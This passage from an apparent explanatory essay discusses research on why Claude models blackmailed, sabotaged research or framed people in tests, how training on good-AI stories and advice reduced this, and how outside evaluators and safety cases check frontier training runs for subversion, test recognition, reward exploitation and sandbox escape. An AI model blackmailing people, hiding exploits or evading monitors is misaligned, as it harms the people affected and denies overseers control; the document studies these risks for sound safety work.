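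They give several pieces of evidence. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the safety training affected the character called Claude more than other AI characters. The team also trained a base model (one that had only been through pretraining) on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it ordinary chat training. It misbehaved significantly less than a model that hadn't been trained on the stories, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

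In a larger experiment, the team used documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants the model to have) together with positive stories. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later RL.

The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. The rates below are averages over three tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

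| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with the assistant behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the assistant also reasoning about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
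| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | | 19% |

The advice examples are the most interesting because the user has the dilemma and the assistant only talks about it. Training on them used about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

### How strong the evidence is

A treatment can work without revealing the cause of the problem. There is good evidence that Claude's safety training had a gap, since several ways of filling it reduced the misbehaviour, but the evidence that stories about evil AIs had filled the gap is weaker. Anthropic has said publicly that it believes the original source was internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, while Kutasov and colleagues say more cautiously that the model most likely learned its expectations from science fiction.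 They tested adding stories about good AIs, but they didn't pretrain a model without the stories about bad ones. They also didn't train the comparison model on an equal amount of fiction about another subject, so part of the benefit might have come from something else in the added text. They are unsure which features of the stories matter.

The case against the other two explanations also has a weakness. Kutasov and colleagues infer that RL wasn't the source of the problem because alignment improved during RL even in a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. But that run used only environments designed to teach harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether training for coding and other skills made Claude 4 more willing to blackmail, which is the second explanation.

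The cleanest test would be to pretrain two models on text that differs only in how the AIs in it behave. In a January 2026 paper, Cameron Tice and colleagues did something close to this with 6.9-billion-parameter models. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs to the pretraining data made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved ones reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. So text about AIs can cause this kind of behaviour, for which the influence scores from 2023 were weaker evidence. It is still unknown how much of Opus 4's 96% came from such text.

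The remedy also made the test scores less useful as evidence. Palat cites the perfect score of a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as a sign of success, but Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on dilemmas closely modelled on the test. They warn that such training can lower the measured rate without making the model much better in general. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Opus 4.5's score of 0% is better evidence because that model was not trained on those dilemmas.

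Anthropic could investigate this because it had the base model, the training data and the computing power to train many variants. It saw from the training data that the safety data contained no tools, and ran experiments to test whether this explained the behaviour. Nobody had a theory that predicted how training on 3 million tokens of advice would change what the model did with an executive's email.

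### What outside evaluators need

An outside evaluator with access only to the finished Opus 4 could have discovered the blackmail, but not the missing tool data. A LessWrong post, *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, proposes three levels of access to fill such gaps. At the first level, evaluators test intermediate checkpoints. At the second, they inspect what went into training, including fine-tuning data, RL environments and rollouts. At the third, the developer also documents and shares the decisions it made along the way. According to the post, developers have little reason to grant deep access until evaluators have a reliable method, but evaluators can't develop that method without access.

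An agreement between Apollo Research and OpenAI is an early attempt to get past this. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 16 November, six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of its successors. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that they will assess:

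- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and attacks don't bring it out.
- Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, the results of RL runs with their rewards and any available reasoning, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. This is the right material for testing the first claim. Apollo can use the rewards and rollouts to check whether subversive attempts scored higher than honest ones at the same task. It can also query the checkpoints to see whether the tendency grew during the run, as Apollo did when it measured reward-seeking in o3.

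The access has considerable limits, though. It covers only agreed claims, models and periods, so a reward that encouraged subversion in some other run would be missed. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. It can also ask for redactions in the two public reports, and Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

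OpenAI also chooses which employees the evaluators may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group called Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees tell evaluators what they are missing. Her objection seems important, because a large company's training record is too big to read without some idea of where to look. An engineer who knows that one team's grader behaved strangely could save an evaluator weeks. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

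Time is also limited. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong or overconfident. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Apollo has four months, which is a great improvement, but it will also have to sample the material.

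OpenAI's other three agreements are narrower or have different aims. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in the company's largest RL run, with access to its checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges that this covers less than the broad survey METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

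### Safety cases for a run in progress

OpenAI describes these assessments as a complement to its safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Regulators of other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear power, have long asked for safety cases before a system goes into use. A safety case made at that stage would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack, as would a test just before release.

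In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out what the first guidelines ask for:

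- For alignment, developers should clean up training environments so that they don't reward cheating, using both agents and human reviewers. They should also track how often the model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- For containment, they should attack their own sandboxes and every service the model can reach, using checkpoints from frontier runs, and fix what they find.
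- For monitoring, they should watch for misaligned actions live, with a system that can pause the run automatically. They should also store transcripts so that nobody, including the model, can alter them later.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company also trains frontier models without live internet access.

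People can test most of such a case's claims about containment and monitoring without a theory of training, because those claims are about ordinary systems. For example, if a monitor catches all of 300 staged escape attempts, its true miss rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1%. However, the staged attempts may not resemble the ones a model would invent. A later checkpoint may also be better at escaping, so the developer has to repeat the tests during the training run.

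The claim about alignment is harder because it concerns training that hasn't happened yet. A developer can show that the current checkpoint behaves well in many tests and that the graders seem sound, but nobody can reliably predict how the next thousand updates will change the model's behaviour. The developer can continue training for a short stretch, test the model again, and stop if something has changed, much as test pilots had to do before there was a theory of flutter. This works for a trait that grows slowly and shows up in tests, but it offers little protection against one that appears suddenly or that the model has learned to hide.

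In its plan, OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment during training, so it depends more on sandboxes and monitors at that stage. A safety case of this kind is an argument that the model would probably do little damage even if training had gone wrong. This is a more modest claim than saying training will go right, and existing evidence can support it.

The alignment part of the case also needs tests that haven't influenced the training. The guidelines recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their environments, but this could teach models to hide the exploitation, as training against a monitor can. Kutasov and colleagues evaluated their changes on scenarios they had kept out of the training data. A reviewer of a safety case would need to know which tests the developer had kept out of training, which is in the record of the run.
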